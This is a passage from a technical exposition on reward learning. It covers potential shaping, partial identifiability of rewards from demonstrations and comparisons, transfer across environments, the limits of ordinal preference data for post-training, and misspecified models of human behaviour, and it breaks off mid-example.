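Demonstrations can leave a very large set of possible reward functions. If an algorithm assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally, the set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every action is equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one could also reward only what the demonstrator did. That reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but adds no information to them.

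Slightly stronger assumptions rule out the zero reward. If people are Boltzmann-rational, a zero reward would make them choose actions at random, so any regularity in their behaviour is evidence against it. If demonstrators are optimal and take each optimal action at least occasionally, a zero reward would lead them to take every possible action, so any action they never take rules it out. But some other changes to the reward still don't affect the data.

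### Potential shaping

The best-known change of this kind comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each situation and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

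The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Situations that end the run have a potential of zero.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor with a door at the far end. It can step right, step left or wait. Going through the door earns 10, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If we give the three cells potentials of 2, 5 and 8, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns $0+0.9\times5-2=2.5$, and the other rewards change in the same way.

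| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Step from cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Step from cell 3 through the door | 10 | 2 |
| Waiting in cell 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Return for going straight to the door from cell 1 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Return for waiting once in cell 1, then going | 7.29 | 5.29 |
| Return for going straight to the door from cell 3 | 10 | 2 |

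The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over a run. Shaping adds a cell's potential when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot moves on. These amounts cancel, leaving only the subtraction of the starting cell's potential, so the return of every run from cell 1 falls by exactly 2.

The best policy is still to go straight to the door. The direct run still beats the slower one by 0.81, so a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers it 69% of the time under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in cell 1 likewise steps right rather than waiting 69% of the time under either reward. Only a direct label of the return can distinguish the two rewards, since it would be 8.1 under one and 6.1 under the other.

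Some shaping doesn't change even that label. If the potential of cell 1 is 0 instead of 2, the first step earns 4.5 and the direct run earns 8.1 again. So a label for a whole run doesn't show how the reward is divided among its steps.

Comparisons can reveal shaping if the runs start in different places. Under the true reward, a direct run from cell 3 scores 10 and one from cell 1 scores 8.1, but the shaped reward reverses their order, with scores of 2 and 6.1. Annotators of language-model answers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the reward for each prompt has an unknown offset. This offset matters when a system has to trade off reward on one prompt against reward on another.

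### What each source leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function would leave the data from each source unchanged. The results cover potential shaping and several other kinds of change.

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose the floor by the door is slippery, so that a step from cell 3 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Rewards of 10 for getting through and 0 for slipping average 8, as do rewards of 0 for getting through and 40 for slipping. A demonstrator has to choose the step before knowing its result, so their choices depend only on the average.

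An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation. Formally, there must be a function $\Psi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every situation and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the original reward. Here $\Psi$ acts as the value of each situation under the new reward.

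Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps single-step rewards in the same order and zeros at zero, but can change the gaps between them. A mask lets the rewards of certain steps take any value, such as impossible steps, which can never happen, or unreachable steps, which cannot happen in any run from a permitted start.

| Source | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
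|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Optimality-preserving transformations in the situations the demonstrator visits. Elsewhere almost any change, provided it doesn't make a detour there worthwhile |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, and a mask of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least potential shaping with equal potentials at all starts, positive scaling, and a mask of unreachable steps. The full list is unknown |
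| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always positive scaling and a mask of impossible steps. In some environments, every zero-preserving monotonic transformation |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starts, and a mask of unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments | Only a mask of impossible steps |
| Exact labels of the return of whole runs | Potential shaping with zero potential at all starts, and a mask of unreachable steps |
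| Exact labels of the return of fragments | Only a mask of impossible steps |

Optimal demonstrations leave the most about the reward function undetermined. If the demonstrator never waits in the corridor, the penalty for waiting could be 1 or 1,000, and more optimal demonstrations would not show which. Boltzmann-rational demonstrators sometimes wait, and how often they wait reveals the penalty. Even the overall scale of the reward is then identifiable, but only because the theorem assumes that the rationality parameter $\beta$ is known.

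As with the robot's cup, mistakes also make comparisons more informative, and Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing a single step with a fragment that contains no steps and so has a return of zero. If people prefer the step with probability $P$, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

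In the corridor, people would prefer the first step to nothing 50% of the time under the true reward and 92% of the time under the shaped one. This is an upper limit on what comparisons can provide, since annotators rarely compare something with nothing. If they only compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their choice probabilities. The result also assumes that we know the exact choice frequencies and that people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

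The rows for labels also rest on a strong assumption, that the labels are exact numerical returns. Human ratings can stretch or compress the scale, as in the model of Ji and colleagues, so an automatic measurement, such as a game score, fits the theorem better. The whole table also assumes that people behave as the algorithm expects. Skalse and colleagues note that this is unlikely to hold perfectly, and human irrationality that the algorithm doesn't account for causes errors of a different kind.

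### When the ambiguity is harmless, and when it is not

An algorithm doesn't need the true reward if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues show that exact return labels, Boltzmann-rational comparisons, and both kinds of demonstrations all suffice for finding an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they give only the order of outcomes, which is not always enough to choose between actions with uncertain results.

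This guarantee covers only fully optimal policies. Training often falls short of optimality, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. If a robot cannot avoid every mistake, its best choice depends on whether the penalty for waiting is 1 or 1,000.

Reusing the reward in a new environment is riskier. On the slippery floor, the two rewards for the step through the door both averaged 8. On a dry floor, where the step always succeeds, the first reward gives 10 and the second gives nothing. On an icier floor, where the step succeeds half the time, they average 5 and 20. One of the other rewards that fit the same demonstrations gives 80 for getting through and −280 for slipping. It also averages 8 on the original floor, but −100 on the icier one.

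Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics differ, meaning wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the two environments. For any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, some S′-redistribution produces them without changing the expected rewards in the old one. The proof solves one linear equation for each environment, and a solution always exists because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. The demonstrations therefore place no constraint on the expected reward of the affected actions in the new environment.

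A result this strong requires a reward that depends on where a step ends. Many algorithms treat the reward as depending only on the situation and the action, which rules out S′-redistribution but brings back a problem with potential shaping. In its original form, shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, because the potentials always match the situations the robot enters. If the algorithm stores rewards by situation and action, the potentials match only the old dynamics, so shaping may not preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics change.

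In the corridor, for instance, the shaped reward is 2.5 for stepping right in cell 1 and −0.5 for waiting in cell 2. Suppose cell 2 of a new corridor is a ramp, so a robot that waits there rolls back to cell 1. Under the stored reward, stepping up and rolling back forever gives a discounted total of 10.8, while going to the door gives 6.1. The robot therefore never leaves, although its true return is zero.

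Exact return labels and Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole runs have an advantage here because people judge the runs after seeing how they turned out. Their answers would therefore distinguish a reward for getting through the door from a reward for slipping. According to the table, these sources leave only shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. If the reward model scores each step by where it ends, the shaping is harmless under new dynamics too. The reward then transfers to any environment that has the same discount factor and contains only steps that were reachable in the old one. No source can guarantee the reward for steps that only the new environment makes possible.

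### Demonstrations from more than one environment

More demonstrations from the same environment cannot solve the transfer problem, but demonstrations from a different one can. Cao and colleagues begin with a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which leads to Boltzmann-like choices. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the observed chance of action $a$ in situation $s$. For any function $v$ that assigns a value to each situation, the reward

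$$f(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big]$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, and no other rewards do. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With three cells and three actions, the reward consists of nine numbers. The observed probabilities supply only six, because they sum to one in each cell, so one number per cell remains open. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite environments to continuous ones.

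Cao and colleagues remove this freedom with demonstrations from two people who have the same reward but different discount factors. In the corridor, suppose the second person is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.25. When choosing between stepping right and waiting in cell 1, this person steps right 62% of the time under the true reward and 93% of the time under the shaped reward, which was built for a discount factor of 0.9. The first person behaves the same way under both rewards, so the second person's choices are needed to tell them apart.

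Two sufficiently different environments have the same effect. The exact condition is that the pair be value-distinguishing. Suppose $w$ and $\tilde w$ are functions of the situation for which

$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[w(s')\big]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde T}\big[\tilde w(s')\big]$$

for every situation and action, where $T$ and $\tilde T$ are the dynamics of the two environments and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ the discount factors. The pair is value-distinguishing if this forces at least one of the functions to be constant. In other words, no change except a constant shift can stay hidden in both settings. The reward is then identifiable up to that constant.

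Cao and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could recover the true reward from optimal behaviour in a randomly generated problem with 10 situations and 5 actions. They gave it the exact optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and started its search from six random points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. This failure cannot have come from too little data, because the algorithm had the exact policy. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

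The discount-factor version would be hard to use with real people, because someone would have to find two demonstrators with the same goals but different patience, and measure the patience of each. Changing the environment is easier, but Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are similar, the equations may be poorly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

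The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee transfer even without full identification. An assumption about the reward can also replace a second environment. If the reward depends only on the robot's cell, shaping must add the same amount whether the robot steps, waits or backs up, so all the potentials must be equal. But the assumption is false if, say, moving uses energy and waiting does not.

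In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the environments in which experts give demonstrations. Their algorithm chooses the environment where the next demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. In a test with 100 small mazes and simulated experts, it performed as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random there, which showed that no ordinary cell was better than any other.

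In a second test, Villin and colleagues trained on randomly generated environments and measured the worst shortfall in return over 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the shortfall was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 with cycling, and 0.244 when the demonstrations all came from one environment. Copying the expert's actions from one environment, without inferring a reward, gave 0.200. A reward inferred in a single environment therefore transferred less well than imitation, although transfer is the usual reason for inferring a reward.

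These results come from small environments with rewards that are linear in known features, and the proofs assume an expert with a known $\beta$. The version that did best also skipped the warm-up phase that the theoretical guarantee requires. Even with that guarantee, an error remains in new environments that depend on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal.

### Acting on an ambiguous reward

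Sometimes no further feedback is available, and an algorithm has to act on what it has. Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

$$x^*\in\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. When $x$ is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the gap between its return and the best return possible there.

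Suppose the slippery floor is now dry, and only two rewards remain in the set. The first gives 10 for getting through the door, and the second gives 0 for getting through and 40 for slipping. The robot can take the door or a side entrance that is worth 4 under both rewards. If it takes the door, it loses nothing under the first reward and 4 under the second. If it takes the side entrance, it loses 6 under the first and nothing under the second. The door is the robust choice because it loses at most 4.

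The smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. A large value suggests that more feedback is needed before relying on the result. However, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower problem than choosing a policy. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint.

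In one example, a simulated person cares about the items along a road, and the true difference in value between two policies is 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons narrowed the possible difference to a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been off by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback hadn't determined which policy the person preferred, and an algorithm that reported a single reward would have hidden that uncertainty.

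*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) argues that a policy that guards against the worst case can be too conservative and hard to compute. Finding one also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because the worst-case loss can otherwise be infinite, and it is unclear how the choice of limit biases the result. The paper instead proposes a policy that does well on average over a bounded part of the feasible set. An algorithm can find this policy by planning with the average of the reward functions in that part.

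The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that even equal weights for all rewards between −1 and 1 make some demonstrator policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their alternative weights remove this bias but cannot supply missing information. Where the demonstrations give no information about the new environment, the weights determine what the robot does.

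## What is lost when only the order of two outcomes is recorded?

Real models have limited capacity, and developers keep them close to the pretrained model during training, so a change that improves some answers makes others worse. If a model could instead give the best possible answer to every prompt, it would be enough to know which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Training had improved the model on some prompts at the expense of others, and the data contained no information about which trades were worthwhile.

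Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. On a medical prompt, model A corrects a dangerous error in model B's answer, an improvement worth 100. On the other two prompts, model B's answers are slightly better in style, an improvement worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, so counting wins selects model B, although model A is better by 99.6 in total.

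No algorithm can avoid such mistakes. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too. The unknown offset in each prompt's reward doesn't affect which model is better, since both models answer the same prompts and the offset adds equally to their totals. The algorithm fails because it has no common scale for the reward gaps on different prompts.

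The same issue arises when people evaluate finished models. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 queries, half of which a model should decline to answer, and gave each query its own penalty for error. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded correctly to 71% of the queries and GPT-5.6 Sol to 69%, but when errors were weighted by their penalties, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, with 0.73 to Haiku's 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalties are rough estimates that were themselves derived from comparisons. Language models picked the most and least harmful failures from sets of four, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these picks into numbers.

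### Abilities as candidates, queries as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use a simplified model of post-training to study how large the loss can get. In this setup, a pretrained model has a fixed set of abilities, which they call circuits, and post-training only changes which ability handles which query. The model maps each query to an internal representation, then picks an ability based on that representation. The same ability therefore handles all queries with the same representation, even if different abilities would suit them best.

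This resembles an election in which the abilities are the candidates and the queries are the voters. With numbers filled in, their introductory example has three queries that the model cannot tell apart:

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 |

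The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard training on comparisons ranks options in the same way. Such training therefore picks A, although C has the highest total value because it is close to the best option on every query, though never the best itself. A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because different values can produce the same rankings. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but A would be the right choice.

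Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that something similar can happen to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. If there are $m$ abilities, some objective exists for which

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best model that post-training could reach}}{\text{average value of the model it produces}}\;\ge\;c\sqrt m,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The bound holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and noiseless, and the algorithm can request new ones as it learns.

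To see where the square root comes from, take 100 abilities and divide the queries into 10 equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Ability 1 ranks first for group 1, ability 2 for group 2, and so on. Whatever mix of abilities the algorithm settles on, it uses at least one of these ten no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this rarely used ability is worth almost 1 for the group where it ranks first, while any ability is worth about 0.01 for the other nine groups. The trained model then averages at most 0.019. A model that always used the rarely used ability would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 400 abilities and 20 groups, the factor is nearly eleven.

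The result depends on several assumptions. The first is that post-training redirects existing abilities rather than creating new ones. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi support this with evidence that reasoning behaviours already exist in pretrained models and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. The second is that there are far more kinds of query than the model can tell apart. If the model could recognise each query and use the best ability for it, comparisons would be enough, and in the full version of the theorem the guaranteed loss disappears as the number of representations approaches the number of queries. The values must also be fine-grained, and the comparisons must give no indication of how much better one outcome is. Finally, the theorem is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that a bad objective exists for every model, but not that the objectives developers care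 about are bad ones.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that reasoning is one of the bad cases, because robust strategies such as backtracking, in which a model goes back over its work and tries another route, are compromise candidates. Suppose a careful strategy solves ten problems out of ten and a direct one solves seven. If annotators prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, the direct strategy wins seven comparisons to three. An automatic outcome check would give the careful strategy ten points and the direct one seven.

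A test of the first half of this argument used 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, under both standard and minimal instructions. This is evidence of a preference for short answers, but the annotator was simulated and the test left out problems that only backtracking would solve. Developers could tell annotators to reward backtracking, but only if they already know that it helps. They could also ask annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. The careful strategy would then win three comparisons to none, but this works only where a coarse measure of success is enough.

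### Can choice frequencies reveal the size of a gap?

The size of the gap between two outcomes is hardest to recover when comparisons are noiseless. If one person follows the Bradley-Terry model and repeats each comparison many times, how often they choose the outcome they value less shows the size of the gap, as with the robot's cup. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) accept this point in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if people don't follow the model, training finds the closest choice probabilities the model can represent. Comparisons can therefore show the size of a gap if choice probabilities are available and measure how much an improvement is worth.

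Both conditions are doubtful. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of answers, which doesn't show how often one answer beats the other. A reward model can still use information from similar pairs, but large gaps would be hard to measure even with repeated comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons if the gap is 5, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10.

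A frequency also depends on how easy the difference is to see. An obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice may both lose nearly every time, although one matters far more. The opposite error is possible too. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. In this model, the log-odds of choosing an answer are

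$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap in reward, $\beta$ measures the annotator's attention to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for the first answer. A gap of 1 seen with full attention ($\beta=1$) and a gap of 10 seen with a tenth of it produce the same choices. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three quantities, however many there are.

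Pooling different people's choices causes another problem, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with $\beta=5$, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0 to 20% of users, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1 to the other 80%. The minority chooses A 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons and the options look equally good, even though A's average value is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. The minority's strong preference counts for too little because the probability of choosing the better option levels off as the gap in value grows. If each user gives only one comparison, no algorithm can detect the difference in average value.

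The reply also depends on the exact link between value and choice, which nobody can determine from the comparisons alone. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two answers' combined value. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 then produce the same 75% win rate as values of 0.03 and 0.01, so win rates show the ratio between two values but not the difference. Under this model, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of abilities rather than to its square root.

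### Strength scales and gambles

Annotators can also state how strongly they prefer an answer, as they do in the HelpSteer2 dataset. In principle this recovers the missing information about the size of the difference, because ranking the gaps between answers can determine their values up to a shift and a scale. However, annotators may choose a top category such as "much better" both when the worse answer omits a paragraph and when it recommends a fatal dose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats the categories much as the ordered logit model treats ratings, with learned cutpoints between them, but no cutpoint can separate two gaps that got the same label.

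In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models gain from information about the strength of preferences. Their method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model to predict larger reward gaps for the stronger ones. When annotators labelled strength themselves as "slight" or "clear", accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test was 0.6 percentage points higher than with plain Bradley-Terry training, which was not a statistically significant difference. When strength was measured by agreement among four annotators, accuracy was 3.0 points higher. Agreement is a rough measure of how often people choose each option, so this result supports the idea that choice frequencies contain useful information about magnitude, although collecting them required four annotators' answers per pair. Using response times to measure strength did not help, perhaps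 because annotators also had to fill in other fields.

Gambles are the classic way to measure value without relying on mistakes. Suppose a person is indifferent between the cup on the edge of the shelf and a gamble with a one-third chance of the cup in the middle and a two-thirds chance of a broken cup. The reward for the edge must then be a third of the way from the reward for a broken cup to the reward for the middle, which matches the true rewards of 0 for broken, 1 for the edge and 3 for the middle. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between gambles over whole runs determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

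For language models, the gambles would have to span different prompts, because the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof can agree on every gamble between answers to a single prompt and still disagree about which prompt matters more. An annotator would have to weigh a guaranteed gain in style on one prompt against a chance of correcting the medical error on another. If the style gain is worth 0.2 and the correction is worth 100, the annotator would be indifferent at a chance of 0.2%, which is probably too small for most people to judge well.

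People's answers to such questions also depend on the format. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models a choice between a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75, which have the same average payoff. A risk-averse person may choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, because some gambles are harder than others to compare with a sum of money. Prices can therefore be an unreliable measure of value too.

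Annotators do not need to give a magnitude for every judgment. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor if the number of numerical questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, annotators might flag especially bad answers and only compare the rest.

### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the common scale. For each pair of answers, labellers picked the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The reward model then learns to match these amounts by minimising

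$$L=\sum_i\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i')-\hat r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the stated payment for moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$. They also adapted direct preference optimisation to the same target. With complete and accurate payments, this selects the best available model, provided that money has the same value to a person at every amount.

Five labellers supplied over 25,000 judgments on chatbot conversations. Some judgments were in dollars, and others were relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labellers reported informally that stating an amount added 6 to 10% to the time per judgment, which is a small increase if the figure holds up. The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds stated and real payments broadly similar. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put different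 labellers on one scale. This corrects for labellers who tend to state larger or smaller amounts, but it would also erase a real difference in how much two people care. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

To test the data, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on payments and another on comparisons, then had both predict held-out payments. The model trained on payments had a 56% lower squared error. This shows that the payments contain a learnable signal, but the measure favours that model because it was trained to minimise the same error. For example, if three payments are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have the right proportions but an average squared error of 4.7, while predicting 2 every time gives an error of 0.7. A fairer test would first rescale the comparison-trained model's predictions.

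Whitfill and Slocum also compared the payment data with a logistic curve and took the data's sharper peak and thinner tails as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair and makes no assumption about how the gap between outcomes varies from one pair to another.

The training experiments are more informative. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. These figures total more than 100% because both methods counted as right if the labeller was indifferent. This is the most direct evidence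 that payments help with trade-offs. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising early results, so the size of the advantage may be partly luck.

In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labellers. Training on its exact reward gaps led to a 50% higher average reward than training on the order alone. The gaps contained no human error, so the result measures the value of perfect magnitudes.

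The third experiment used the human payments to train a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
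| Preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Training with payments hardly changed how often the model got a pair right, but shifted its successes from style towards substance. The importance weights are better evidence than the payment weights, because they don't come from the labellers whose payments were used in training. The gains are modest, though, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The gains also vary with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a tenth of the penalty, the advantage on payment-weighted pairs grew from 4 percentage points to 28. With two and a half times the penalty, it was 5 points, but both methods then produced the preferred answer only 34% of the time.

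## What goes wrong when the assumed model of human behaviour is false?

Suppose a person eats a second dessert every evening. They may care more about dessert than about their health, or they may care more about their health but give too much weight to the next few minutes. A household robot should keep buying dessert in the first case and stop in the second. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so an algorithm's inference depends on the model of human behaviour it assumes. If that model is misspecified, meaning that people don't behave as it describes, more data will not correct the error.

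### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation of the observed policy $\pi$ is any pair for which

$$p(R)=\pi .$$

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even when the person's action in every situation is known. This ambiguity is worse than what remains under a correct human model, which demonstrations from other environments can reduce. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

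When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations do very well on this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take, and their planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The programs for these explanations are little longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behaviour.

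A sensible explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Preferring simpler explanations also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long. For example, a person who wants to be healthy could be described as wanting to be ill but always pursuing the opposite of what they want.

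Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that algorithms need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. Modest assumptions may be enough. Suppose the dessert eater rates evenings with one dessert 8 out of 10 and evenings with two 5 out of 10. If we assume the ratings are sincere, an algorithm can use them as the reward, compare them with the person's behaviour to learn how their planning goes wrong, and apply this to choices nobody rated, such as staying up late. Giving a rating is also behaviour, so nothing in the data proves that the ratings are sincere, but sincerity is a much weaker assumption than rationality in every choice.

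*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries two such assumptions with a neural network that learns to imitate the person's planner. The network either starts out nearly rational and adapts to the person's behaviour, or first learns from tasks where the reward is known. This improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality, partly because the network planned less accurately than an exact method.

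### How much does a small error cost?

Most algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour assume in advance how people choose actions, usually that they choose optimally or Boltzmann-rationally. Real people differ measurably from both models, so the question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which errors each model tolerates when data are unlimited. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential pattern. It can therefore handle clumsiness, but not a habit that makes a bad action the usual one, like the nightly dessert. If the inferred reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly,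 the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of the rationality parameter $\beta$, which just multiplies every reward by the same number.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward function can then be from the true one. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, no algorithm based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

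For example, suppose a person can take a direct road, which earns 1, or a detour of two steps, which earn 0 and then 1.2. Their discount factor is 0.95, so the detour is worth 1.14 to them and they prefer it. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will accept any rewards $a$ and $b$ for the two steps that satisfy

$$a+0.9\,b=1.14 .$$

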